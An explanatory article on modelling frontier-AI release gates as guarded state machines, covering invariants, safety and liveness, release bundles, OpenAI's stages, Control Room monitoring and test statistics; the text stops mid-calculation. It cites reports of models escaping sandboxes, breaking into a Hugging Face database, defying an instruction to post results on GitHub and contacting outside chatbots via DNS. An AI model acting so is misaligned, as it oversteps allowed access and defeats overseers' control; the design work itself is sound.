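# State-machine models for gating the fine-tuning, release and rollback of AI models

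## What a guarded state machine is

A state machine describes a system by listing the states it can be in and the possible moves between them. Engineers use state machines for systems that react to outside events, such as telephones, communication networks and aircraft controls. In a guarded state machine, each move also has a test that must pass before the move can happen.

The same method can describe how a developer trains, reviews, releases and withdraws an AI model. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and for moves that give such a model more users, more access or more autonomy. The test on such a move is a release gate. A review procedure is fairly easy to write down, but it is harder to ensure that no person or software can bypass the review undetected.

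### One model version, three states

A model version has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A developer might keep a register that lists each version as a candidate, in internal use, or in public release. This status is the version's *state*. Internal use, or internal deployment, means the developer's own staff and systems run the model.

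An *event* is something that can change the state, such as a release. A *guard* is the condition that must be true before an event may happen. A *transition* is a move from one state to another, caused by an event whose guard is true. Harel (1987) describes this pattern in *Statecharts*: when an event occurs in state A and condition C is true at that moment, the system moves to state B.

The guards in the example depend on whether anyone has approved the move, so the state must include approvals as well as one of the three labels. The register holds both. The version starts as a candidate with no approvals on file, and the machine has four events.

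| Event | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approve for internal use | Reviewers have signed | Approval for internal use goes on file |
| Start internal use | Version is a candidate; approval for internal use is on file | Version is in internal use |
| Approve for public release | Reviewers have signed | Approval for public release goes on file |
| Release | Version is in internal use; approval for public release is on file | Version is in public release |

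An *invariant* is a statement that must be true in every state the machine can reach. The obvious one here is that if the version is in public release, an approval for public release is on file. *Chapter I. Introduction*, which opens Abrial's textbook on the Event-B method, explains how to check an invariant without trying every possible history. For each event, one assumes that the invariant and the event's guard are true, and proves that the invariant is still true after the event. In the example, the invariant holds at the start because the version is only a candidate. The two approval events only add to the file. Starting internal use does not put anything into public release, and the release event's guard requires that approval for public release is on file. So no sequence of these four events can violate the invariant.

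Adding a fifth event, "revoke approval for public release", with no guard can make the invariant false. If the first four events run in order and the approval is then revoked, the version is still in public release but no longer has approval. A sequence of allowed events that makes the invariant false is a *counterexample*. One repair is to make revocation also take the model out of public release. Another is to weaken the invariant so that it requires approval only at the moment of release. These are very different policies, and a written rule that "public models must have approval" could mean either.

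### A flow chart and a machine that refuses

A developer could also draw its process as a flow chart, with boxes for training, evaluation, review and release. The boxes are usually activities, and the arrows show their normal order. The chart doesn't specify what happens if someone requests a release halfway through the evaluation. In the state machine, the guard is false at that point, so the release cannot happen.

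A flow chart is as exact as any state machine if each arrow has a formula that must be true whenever the program has reached that arrow. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, added such formulas to ordinary flow charts and used them for machine-checkable proofs about programs with several processes. Most office flow charts are less exact because they lack these formulas, not because of how they are drawn.

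But even an exact model cannot prevent an event from being carried out when its guard is false. Abrial's chapter compares formal models to blueprints: "you cannot drive the blue-print of a car". The developer also needs an *enforcement point*, a component that can refuse to carry out such an event. An example would be serving software that checks the register before it loads any weights.

The table above cannot represent a skipped gate, because an event in it does not occur when its guard is false. If an engineer copies the weights to a public server, that event is missing from the table. The remedy in *Chapter I. Introduction* is to build a closed model, which covers both the controller and its surroundings. For a release process, the surroundings include deployment scripts, storage and staff with access to the weights. People can leave something out because it seems too obvious to state.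 Abrial recalls a huge requirements document for an aircraft alarm system that never ruled out false alarms, because, as the people who wrote it told him, everybody knew that already.

### Safety and liveness

Rules about a release process are of two kinds, safety and liveness, which Lamport named in a 1977 paper. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. "Safety" here is a technical term that covers many rules unrelated to danger.

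The exact definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property P as a set of such sequences. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite one. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
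- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

If a safety property is violated, the violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite history.

"No version enters public release without an approval on file" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a specific release. "Every version submitted for review eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property. Nobody can prove a breach of it from a log, however long, because even after three years the decision could still come. Adding a thirty-day deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because a breach is detectable when the thirtieth day ends. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to hold it to such a promise should therefore include a deadline.

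Many real rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in the rule "Only staff use the model until the review ends, and the review does end", the first half is a safety property and the second half is a liveness property.

Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy, since a machine that never releases anything meets the approval rule. Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that a basic state machine has this gap because it specifies which steps may happen but not which must. It can catch errors of commission, where the system does something wrong, but not errors of omission, where the system fails to act. He adds that errors of commission are more numerous and harder to find, and that engineers often leave errors of omission out of their models. Leaving them out seems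 riskier for release gates than for most software, since failing to suspend a model after bad evidence is an error of omission. This distinction also affects which rules a running monitor can enforce.

### What can happen when a gate is missed

Suppose the approval for public release is not on file and somebody triggers the release anyway. Three things can follow.

The developer can prevent the release of an unapproved model by having the serving software check the register and refuse. If a manager releases the model through an emergency route instead, the log records her name, the time and the missing approval. An engineer could also release it without leaving a record, by editing a configuration file so that public traffic reaches the new weights while the register still lists the version as in internal use.

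Only the engineer's edit is a *silent skip*, a transition made while its guard is false, with no record that the guard was false. The manager's decision is an *override*, a deliberate and recorded transition despite a false guard. It may be a bad decision, but other people can find and dispute it.

A skip can be silent even when the release is logged. If the release script writes "checks passed" by default, the log entry hides the fact that the guard was false. It is also common to mistake a weak evaluation for a skip. When a weak evaluation passes a dangerous model, the guard was true and nobody skipped anything, so the fault is in the evaluation.

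"There are no silent skips" is a safety property, and Lamport's retrospective suggests a way to check it, since any safety property can be written as an invariant if the model has extra variables. Here a single variable is enough. It starts false and becomes permanently true at the first silent skip, and the invariant is that the variable stays false. This works in the model because the model contains every step. In a company, the breach also happens at a definite moment, but an auditor who has only the log cannot find that moment, because the log can be identical to one with no silent skip behind it. So the developer has to close off the unrecorded path or find evidence outside the log, such as by checking which weights the public servers are running.

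### Statecharts, Event-B and TLA+

Three notations for state machines turn up repeatedly in this field.

**Statecharts** are state diagrams in which one box can contain others and independent parts can run side by side. Harel began developing them while consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries, and his paper uses a digital wristwatch as its running example. He wanted to fix a problem with plain state diagrams, where the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of things the diagram tracks. Nesting lets a single "suspend" arrow from a box labelled "in use" cover both internal use and public release. Parallel parts also reduce the number of boxes. Tracking three release states, whether monitoring is on or off, and whether an investigation is open or closed takes twelve boxes in a flat diagram, but only seven in three parallel parts. A "history" arrow returns the system to whichever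 inner state it last left, so it could send a suspended model back to public release with no new check unless the arrow has a guard. Statecharts are good for showing a design to people who have to agree on it. They can also run as simulations, and Harel's *Statecharts in the Making* describes the language as fully executable.

**Event-B**, a notation for proof, grew out of B, an earlier formalism that had already been used in large industrial projects. Abrial's *The Event-B Modelling Notation* (2007) describes a machine as having variables, invariants and events, where each event has guards and actions that change the variables. His textbook, *Modeling in Event-B* (2010), develops the method at length. Its main strength is refinement. The modeller starts with a very small model, perhaps just the three labels, then adds the approvals and later the servers, proving at each step that the new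 model does not contradict the previous one. Failed proofs are also useful, since they often reveal a missing guard or a rule that nobody wrote down. Event-B suits a developer who wants to get the rules right before anyone builds the software.

**TLA+** expresses a state machine as mathematics. It rests on a logic that Lamport introduced in *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1994), where a whole system becomes one formula, Init ∧ □[Next]ᵥ ∧ L. Init describes the starting states, Next the permitted steps, v lists the variables, and L states what must eventually happen. A prime marks a variable's value after the step. The release event from the table looks like this:

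state = internal ∧ public ∈ approvals ∧ state′ = public ∧ approvals′ = approvals

The last clause is easy to forget, but without it the formula would let the approvals change in any way during a release. Engineers mostly use TLA+ with TLC, a model checker that searches the reachable states for one that breaks an invariant. The language suits systems whose parts can get out of sync, such as an approvals database and servers in several regions. It can't express that something holds in 99% of runs, so a claim about an evaluation's error rate has to come from another method. Merz, in *The TLA+ Specification Language*, recommends Lamport's book *Specifying Systems* as the guide to using TLA+.

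### A frontier model from pre-training to withdrawal

The three-state example leaves out most of a real model's lifecycle, which begins with pre-training, when the developer computes the weights from a very large body of text and other data. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights using smaller, chosen datasets or rewards for good answers. It can happen again at any time, and every run produces new weights.

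Evaluation measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Internal deployment usually comes next, then release to a limited group or to everyone. The developer monitors the model during both. Finally, the developer withdraws the version, which means it stops serving it. If an earlier version replaces it, this is called a rollback.

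A state machine for a frontier model also needs events for halting deployment and development, and guards on whatever comes after a halt. METR counted nine policies that, as of December 2025, had conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight that had conditions for halting development.

Both the policies and the developers' accounts of their release stages are written in prose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes three stages with a safety review before each advance. The stages and reviews resemble states and guards, but the description is not a formal model. Prose documents like these cannot rule out that a frontier developer has published a formal model of its release process or keeps one in-house.

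## Choosing the states and what they describe

A developer has to decide whether each status in its model register (candidate, internal use or public release) applies to a model's name, to the file that holds its weights, or to everything that reviewers tested and users will get. This decision comes before the choice of states, because a state machine can only gate changes that it represents.

### A name, a weights file or a release bundle

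Suppose reviewers approve a model called Atlas for public release after testing it with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and no ability to run code. A week later, one team shortens the prompt, another loosens the filter because it blocks too many harmless questions, and a third lets the model run code. Users now have a system that nobody reviewed, but the register still lists Atlas as approved. If the state is attached to the model's name, none of these changes is an event, so no guard applies to them and nobody has technically skipped a gate.

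Attaching the state to the weights file is a bit better. The register can store a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and any retraining changes the digest. But the three changes to Atlas didn't alter the weights, so the digest would have stayed the same. This gap matters in practice. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how "guardrail-free" versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a more capable unreleased model, escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. The public never had access to the guardrail-free versions, but an approval that named only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have covered them.

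The safest thing for a state to describe is a *release bundle*, which consists of the exact weights, system prompt, safeguards and tool permissions that people review and serve together. Changing any part creates a new bundle, which starts as a candidate. An *approval record* is a signed statement that names a bundle, the state it may enter and the version of the rules that permits this.

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) develops a similar idea for AI agents. Every prompt, tool, model or policy is an item whose revisions nobody can edit, so a change always produces a new revision. A "Release Baseline" lists the exact revisions that make up a system and is the unit for release and audit. In the paper's example, someone modifies the prompt of an agent in a larger workflow. The prompt gets the impact status "Local", while the agent and the workflow get "Propagated".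 The organisation should evaluate all three again before trusting them, though nothing has necessarily broken.

Teams edit prompts all the time, so reassessing every dependent item after each edit could take a lot of work. ACM gives each type of link between items a policy. A blocking link can make the dependent items ineligible for use until someone reassesses them, a warning link only flags them for attention, and the other two policies don't propagate changes. But the policy depends only on the type of link, so correcting a typo in a prompt has the same effect on dependent items as deleting its safety instructions. A developer who wants to treat those two edits differently needs a guard that examines the edit itself.

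Even a bundle doesn't fix everything. Permission to use a search engine stays the same when the search engine starts returning different pages.

### OpenAI's three stages as a machine

In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes three stages that its safety reviews treat separately. In research, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work. In external deployment, the models become available more broadly to people and organisations. OpenAI says it relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is less certain that the model behaves as intended.

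The table translates these stages into transitions. Its last column lists what a programmer would still have to ask after reading the definitions.

| Transition | Guard in OpenAI's account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Start research | Sandboxed environment; no live internet for frontier training | Who permits a run to start |
| Research to internal deployment | Safety review | What evidence is enough, and who signs |
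| Internal to external deployment | Safety review | Whether a limited release and a public release need separate reviews |
| Pause training or hold back a model | The company needs more time to meet its safety standards | Whether the model keeps its stage, and what must be true before it moves again |

The definitions also don't specify whether a model can be in two stages at once. For example, employees can use a model that is already on sale while researchers continue to test it. This isn't a problem if each bundle has its own state, because staff who use the weights with extra tools are using a different bundle from the customers.

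According to the account, determinations also "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. A guard must be true or false, so a formal version would need to specify when the group must review a case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is clearer about who decides on safeguards for deployment. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. In a state machine with that rule, leadership's approval would satisfy the guard, and the recommendation would be recorded as evidence.

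### Training and internal use need their own permissions

The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to divide the period before public release into several states with guards. Transformer also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in September 2026 a model in training contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses.

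The 2025 framework put its main gate at deployment. A model with "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" one also needed them during development. OpenAI's controls on research have since become more detailed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused research workloads in which models could run code or use internet tools, and assessed each one before letting it resume. In August, some training and evaluation of its Astra model met the new standards, while many other workloads were still paused pending safer environments. A register with one status for Astra could not have recorded this, because the model was running in some workloads and paused in others.

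During research, the state should belong to the workload. It can't be assigned to a release bundle during training, because the weights change at every step. The record for a training run can list its starting weights, data, environment and network access. When the developer saves a copy of the weights to test or use, that copy enters the register as part of a candidate bundle.

The Insider reports that every research task at OpenAI gets its own identifier in a central system called Control Room, which must give permission before the model can answer. If the model acts as an agent, the task also needs an approved safety justification. These rules do not automatically extend to other stages. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the company's September guidelines, which treat safety cases as a long-term aim, cover only reinforcement learning (training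 by reward).

Internal use brings different risks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November account, reports that employees can let internally deployed models reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure. Moving a model from research to internal use can therefore greatly increase its access without adding outside users. The guard on that move is a release gate, like the guard on public release.

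### MLflow's stages and aliases

Ordinary machine-learning teams have used software registers for years. MLflow, an open-source toolkit, includes a model registry, and the software company Databricks runs a hosted version. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle using the Workspace Model Registry (legacy)* describes the older design, in which each model version has one of four stages. "None" is the initial stage, "Staging" is for testing and validation, "Production" is for versions that have completed testing or review and now serve live applications, and "Archived" is for versions presumed inactive.

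A user with the right permission can change a model version's stage directly. Anyone else can file a transition request, which a permitted user approves or rejects. According to Databricks' *List transition requests*, a request contains the model's name, the version, the target stage and an optional comment. The request has no field for evidence. Someone can post test results as a separate comment, but the approval call does not take them as an input.

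The registry logs who acted and when, with separate entry types for an approved request and an applied transition. An auditor can use this log to look for versions that reached Production without a request. But the log cannot show whether a version had passed its tests, because the registry does not check this.

Databricks now recommends a newer registry that does not support stages. *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes the replacement for stages, the alias, which is a movable name for a model version. A team might give the alias "Champion" to version 1 and later move it to version 2. Batch jobs that load "Champion" then pick up version 2 the next time they run.

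| Record | What it shows | Who may change it | What the registry checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Which of four labels a version has | A user with permission for the move | The user's permission |
| Transition request | A proposed move, who asked for it and any comment | A permitted user approves or rejects it; its creator can cancel it | The approver's permission |
| Alias | Which version a name points to now | The owner of the registered model, with access to its catalog and schema | The user's ownership and access |

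None of the three has a guard on the model's condition. Aliases also record less than stages, since a version without an alias could be new, rejected or retired. Teams can add a tag such as "validation_status: approved", but the call that moves an alias takes only the model's name, the alias and a version number, so an owner could point "Champion" at a version whose tag is still "pending".

An approval for "Champion" would repeat the Atlas mistake, with software that spreads the change automatically. Aliases are still a convenient way to direct traffic, but approval shouldn't be attached to them. Before an alias moves to a new version, something should check that the version is approved.

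### Forward only, or with a way back

ACM's lifecycle for an item is stricter than MLflow's. Quessada-Vial puts six states in order: Draft, Validated, Approved, Released, Deprecated and Archived. A revision can never return to an earlier state, so fixing a fault requires a new revision with its own history. This makes records easier to trust, because nobody can quietly turn a deprecated revision back into a released one. In MLflow, a user with permission can move a version to any of the four stages. Someone could archive a version because of a serious flaw, and a colleague who never heard about the flaw could return it to Production a year later.

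Putting the states in order does not prevent skipped steps, because a jump from Draft to Released also goes forward. Every step still needs its own guard.

False alarms are the main difficulty for a forward-only lifecycle. If a developer suspends a released model and the investigation finds nothing wrong, the developer should be able to release it again. OpenAI has also needed to reverse a pause in research. The Insider reports that the company stopped training its most capable models after the September incident, then resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

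ACM handles this by separating permission to operate from the lifecycle. It calculates a revision's "eligibility" from its lifecycle state, quality, supporting evidence and exposure to changes elsewhere. A released revision can lose eligibility when something it depends on changes and regain it after reassessment, while staying "Released" throughout. Each organisation must supply its own formula for eligibility. Quessada-Vial tested ACM on configurations from three agent frameworks, which differ considerably from a frontier laboratory's releases.

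The same split works for a release bundle. Its *stage* can only move forward, and the last stage is withdrawal. A separate *running status* can switch between running, standby and suspended. Standby suits an older bundle that the developer may need again. A suspended bundle should need a new recorded decision before it runs.

### Parallel and nested states

Stage and running status are parallel states, as in a statechart. Access level, monitoring status and incident status are also useful parallel states.

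A flat diagram of four stages (research, internal use, external release, withdrawal), three access levels (sandbox only, approved systems, live internet) and two incident statuses (clear, open) needs one box for each combination, or 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 boxes. With parallel parts, the designer names only 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 values. Adding monitoring (on or off) raises these figures to 48 and 11, and adding the three running statuses raises them to 144 and 14. ACM also combines separate dimensions instead of building "a single global automaton".

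The parallel version is shorter to write, but the 24 combinations still exist, and some of them are dangerous. Invariants have to rule those out. Two are enough to show how:

- A bundle in research or withdrawn has sandbox access only. This removes 8 combinations.
- No bundle has live internet access while an incident is open. This removes 2 more.

That leaves 14. The second invariant also affects how the designer writes events. If "open an incident" changes only the incident status, a bundle that already has live internet access violates the invariant, so the event must also reduce access in the same step. Reducing access does not create a new bundle, because the bundle's tool permissions set the maximum access and the access level records how much of it is switched on.

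The rules for a model can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI first required its expanded monitoring when models of Sol capability or higher used tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. According to Help Net Security, it extended the requirement to all Astra use involving tools after determining on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. From then on, an unmonitored Astra session involving tools would be a breach, even if Astra itself had not changed. A finding about capability should therefore be an event in the state machine.

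Nesting states also saves effort, because a rule on an outer state applies to every state inside it. If research contains "in training" and "candidate", a single ban on live internet access in research covers both. External release can likewise contain "limited" and "public", but the move from limited to public needs its own guard. If the only guard is on entry to external release, a bundle can go from fifty trusted testers to everyone without another check.

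### A recommended set of states

The right number of states is a matter of judgement. MLflow has four, ACM has six, and an upgrade pipeline for robot skills has eight. For a frontier model, a new state is worth adding when it permits people or the model to do something that no other state permits.

The states below assume that staff use the exact bundle customers will get before its external release. This slows small prompt changes, though the period of internal use for a minor change could be short. When two rows apply to the same bundle, the stricter one takes precedence. "Monitoring on" and "incident clear" add no restrictions, so the table omits them.

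| Part | State | What is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Research: in training | The approved run may update the weights and use the model in a sandbox. Staff may not use it for ordinary work. |
| Stage | Research: candidate | Evaluators may test and attack the fixed bundle in a sandbox. |
| Stage | Internal use | Authorised staff and company systems may use the bundle for the work listed in its approval record. |
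| Stage | External release: limited | Named outside users may also use it, within the limits in the approval record. |
| Stage | External release: public | Anyone who accepts the terms may use it. |
| Stage | Withdrawn | Investigators may run it in a sandbox. It cannot return to an earlier stage. |
| Running status | Running | The developer may serve the bundle to the users its stage permits. |
| Running status | Standby | The developer may keep it ready but not serve it. It may run again if its approval is still valid. |
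| Running status | Suspended | Investigators may run it in a sandbox. It needs a new decision before anyone else uses it. |
| Access level | Sandbox only | The model may use tools inside the sandbox. |
| Access level | Approved systems | The model may also reach the systems listed in its bundle. |
| Access level | Live internet | The model may also reach the internet, if its bundle permits this. |
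| Monitoring status | Off | The developer may store the bundle but not run it with tools. |
| Incident status | Open | Existing use may continue without live internet access, unless someone suspends the bundle. It may not move to a stage with more users. |

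## Writing the conditions for each transition

If a programmer copied OpenAI's requirement for a safety review between stages directly into a state machine, the guard would become true once a review had taken place, even if the reviewers had decided that the model was too dangerous to release. The guard also has to check that the reviewers approved the model, that their approval covers this exact bundle, and that the tests they relied on are recent and still trusted by researchers. These conditions have to be written out because software can't infer what a policy's authors meant.

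### The parts of a guard

Suppose the developer of Atlas has this rule: "We will not release Atlas to the public until testing shows that its safeguards reliably block requests for help with cyberattacks." The table shows the rule written as a guard, using invented numbers.

| Part | Entry for Atlas |
|---|---|
| Evidence | A report on 300 harmful requests, which testers drew at random from a set that the Atlas team has never seen |
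| Release bundle | A digest of the exact weights, system prompt, safeguards and tool permissions in the test |
| Threshold | No harmful answers in 300 trials |
| Expiry | 90 days after the test |
| Signatures | The testing lead and the head of safety |
| Missing evidence | The guard is false, so the release does not happen |

A computer can evaluate most of this as one formula, in which b is the digest of the bundle awaiting release:

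test.bundle = b ∧ test.trials ≥ 300 ∧ test.harmful = 0 ∧ today ≤ test.date + 90 ∧ {testing lead, head of safety} ⊆ test.signers

The last part means both people are among the signers. The software should treat the formula as false if there is no report or any of these fields is empty.

The first part ties the evidence to one bundle. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, notes that outsiders can't confirm that the system an auditor inspected is the one they are using. She contrasts this with operating systems, where each component normally has its own digest, or hash value. Within the company, the formula compares the digests automatically. It can't establish that the testers ran the bundle whose digest they wrote down, which is why signed evidence matters.

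Each signature should go with a specific claim. The testing lead can vouch that the 300 trials took place as described, and the head of safety can vouch that 300 trials of this kind are enough. If both sign a page headed "Approved", nobody can tell later which of them should have noticed that the requests were too easy.

An expiry date is necessary even if the bundle never changes, because people keep finding better ways to get abilities out of the same weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws in California and the EU, treats a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound for this reason. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may stop holding, and it decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. An expiry rule could sensibly draw on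 these practices, though the framework doesn't make permission lapse if OpenAI misses the six-month date.

An expired test or revoked approval does not affect a bundle that is already public unless the state machine has an event that suspends the bundle.

### Why "unknown" must count as "no"

A test result can be good, bad or missing, but a guard is either true or false. For any event that gives a model more users, access or autonomy, a missing result should make the guard false. Otherwise a team that expects a bad result could get the model released by skipping the test.

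A small difference in wording can let an untested bundle through. The guard "no serious flaw is on file" is true for a bundle that nobody has tested, while "a completed test of this bundle found no serious flaw" is false for it. This mistake is especially easy to make with capability thresholds. Because they describe a danger, the obvious guard is "the model has not reached the threshold", which software may evaluate as true if it finds no record that the model has reached it. A safer guard requires a record that someone has ruled out the model having reached the threshold.

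According to its framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Help Net Security reported that the company wanted to do smaller training runs first and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

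Control Room, OpenAI's system for authorising research tasks, applies the same rule to its own failures. The Insider reports that if the service breaks down or an attacker disrupts it, the system blocks every model request until the service recovers. This already covered research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other models within days. An outage therefore also stops harmless work, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile, since a system that allowed every request during an outage would give an attacker a reason to cause one.

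The rule should be reversed for events that reduce access, so that nobody has to prove a model is dangerous before suspending it. OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs as a guard

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

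卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure for starting or continuing a training run. The safety case covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone who didn't write it then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Finally, senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was already following these recommendations when it published them.

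The procedure can be written as a guard on "start or continue run r" with five clauses, all of which must be true. The table separates what software can check from what it can only record.

| Clause | A computer can check | A computer can only record |
|---|---|---|
| A safety case covers r | The case is on file, names r's starting weights, data, environment and network access, and has all three technical parts | Someone's judgement that the argument is sound and covers the important risks |
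| An outsider has dissented | The report refers to the current version of the case, and its author is not on the training team | Whether the author looked hard for problems and felt free to report them |
| The team has responded | Every numbered objection has a reply | Whether the replies answer the objections |
| All three leaders approve | Three signatures from the current holders of these posts refer to the same version | Whether each leader read the case and judged it well |
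| The case is still valid | The expiry date is in the future, and no open finding has the label "may invalidate this case" | Whether a new finding deserves that label |

The expiry date is an addition to 卜's account, in which the case has no fixed end date, but a new problem that might invalidate it, such as a security vulnerability, triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs. A date helps because "continue" is otherwise hard to turn into an event. A date, or a limit on the number of training steps, gives the software a definite moment to evaluate the guard again.

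Writing the guard also exposes choices the prose leaves open. A right of veto could mean the run goes ahead unless a leader objects, or it could mean the run waits until all three have signed. If the chief scientist is on holiday, the run starts under the first reading but waits under the second. The table uses the second because a leader's silence is a kind of missing evidence.

The Chinese wording about the dissent report is also ambiguous and could mean either a member of another team or another member of the same team. The guard above requires someone from outside the team. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi describes the dissents as "pre-mortems", exercises in which people assume that a plan has failed and work out why. This is hard to do honestly when one's own manager needs the plan to succeed.

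An author on another team may still not be independent. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers in 2026. OpenAI says it fired them for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whichever account is right, potential dissenters will have noticed the firings, and a register that compares names with a staff list cannot detect whether this has made them more cautious.

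The approvals also involve a conflict of interest. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the senior managers in charge of a run, such as the head or vice-president of research, are accountable for its safety case, and this counts in their performance reviews. One of the three vetoes may therefore belong to the person running the training. The condition can require that at least two of the signers have no responsibility for the run, which a computer can check.

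Three vetoes may protect less than they appear to. If each leader independently missed 20% of unsafe runs, all three would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the leaders all read the same safety case and work under the same deadlines, so they could easily all miss a risk that the case leaves out, and the share of unsafe runs missed by all three could be close to 20%. This supports thezvi's suggestion of adding the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't concentrated at one level of management.

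### A cyber threshold as a guard

OpenAI's capability thresholds need more translation than its approval rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, and the governance framework applies parts of it to legal requirements. The newer document divides cyber capability into three tiers. A model is in Tier 3 if either of these is true:

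- With tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders don't yet know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

A model reaches the tier if it can do either of these things, so the developer can rule the tier out only by showing that it can do neither. If testers look for zero-day exploits, find none, and never try the second kind of task, the result is still unknown.

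The tier describes a capability and does not by itself forbid anything. The rule on deployment is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. One possible guard for releasing bundle b is:

((exploits ruled out for b ∧ attack strategies ruled out for b) ∨ Tier 3 safeguards approved for b) ∧ remaining risk accepted for b

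Each of these records also needs a date and signatures, like the Atlas test. "Exploits ruled out" then has to become a test, and the test's designer has to decide how to interpret most of the words in the tier's description.

| Words in the tier | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|
| "tool-augmented" | Which tools the model gets, and how much time and computing power |
| "functional" | What an exploit must do in the test environment to count as working |
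| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Which systems go on the list, and how many successes are too many |
| "without human intervention" | Whether a tester may restart a run that gets stuck |

In the third row, the cautious choice is to treat even one success as leaving the question open. A computer can then check that the model attempted every system on the list, with the right tools, and never produced a working exploit, but not whether those systems resemble the ones in the power stations and hospitals that the tier is meant to protect.

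OpenAI sets score levels in advance for tests that stand in for the real danger. A low score can help rule out a new tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers work by human experts and outside evaluators. It then makes a final "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The guard can only represent this judgement as a signed record, but the designer can still require that the low scores exist before anyone signs.

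### What 300 clean trials show

The Atlas guard requires no harmful answers in 300 trials. Suppose the safeguards fail on a fraction p of such requests. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Zero failures in 300 trials bounds the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test of this size would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that Atlas is safe.

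A bound of 1% may be far too loose. If users send 100,000 such requests a day, it could still mean nearly 1,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 470 trials in total, with no further failures.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If the testers write 30 requests and reword each one ten times, and every rewording gets the same result as its original, they have really done 30 trials, and the bound is about 9.5%. Attackers search for requests that work and reuse them, rather than choosing at random, so their success rate can be much higher than the failure rate in the test.

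### Counting attempts

A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If the developer runs the test ten times, independently, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

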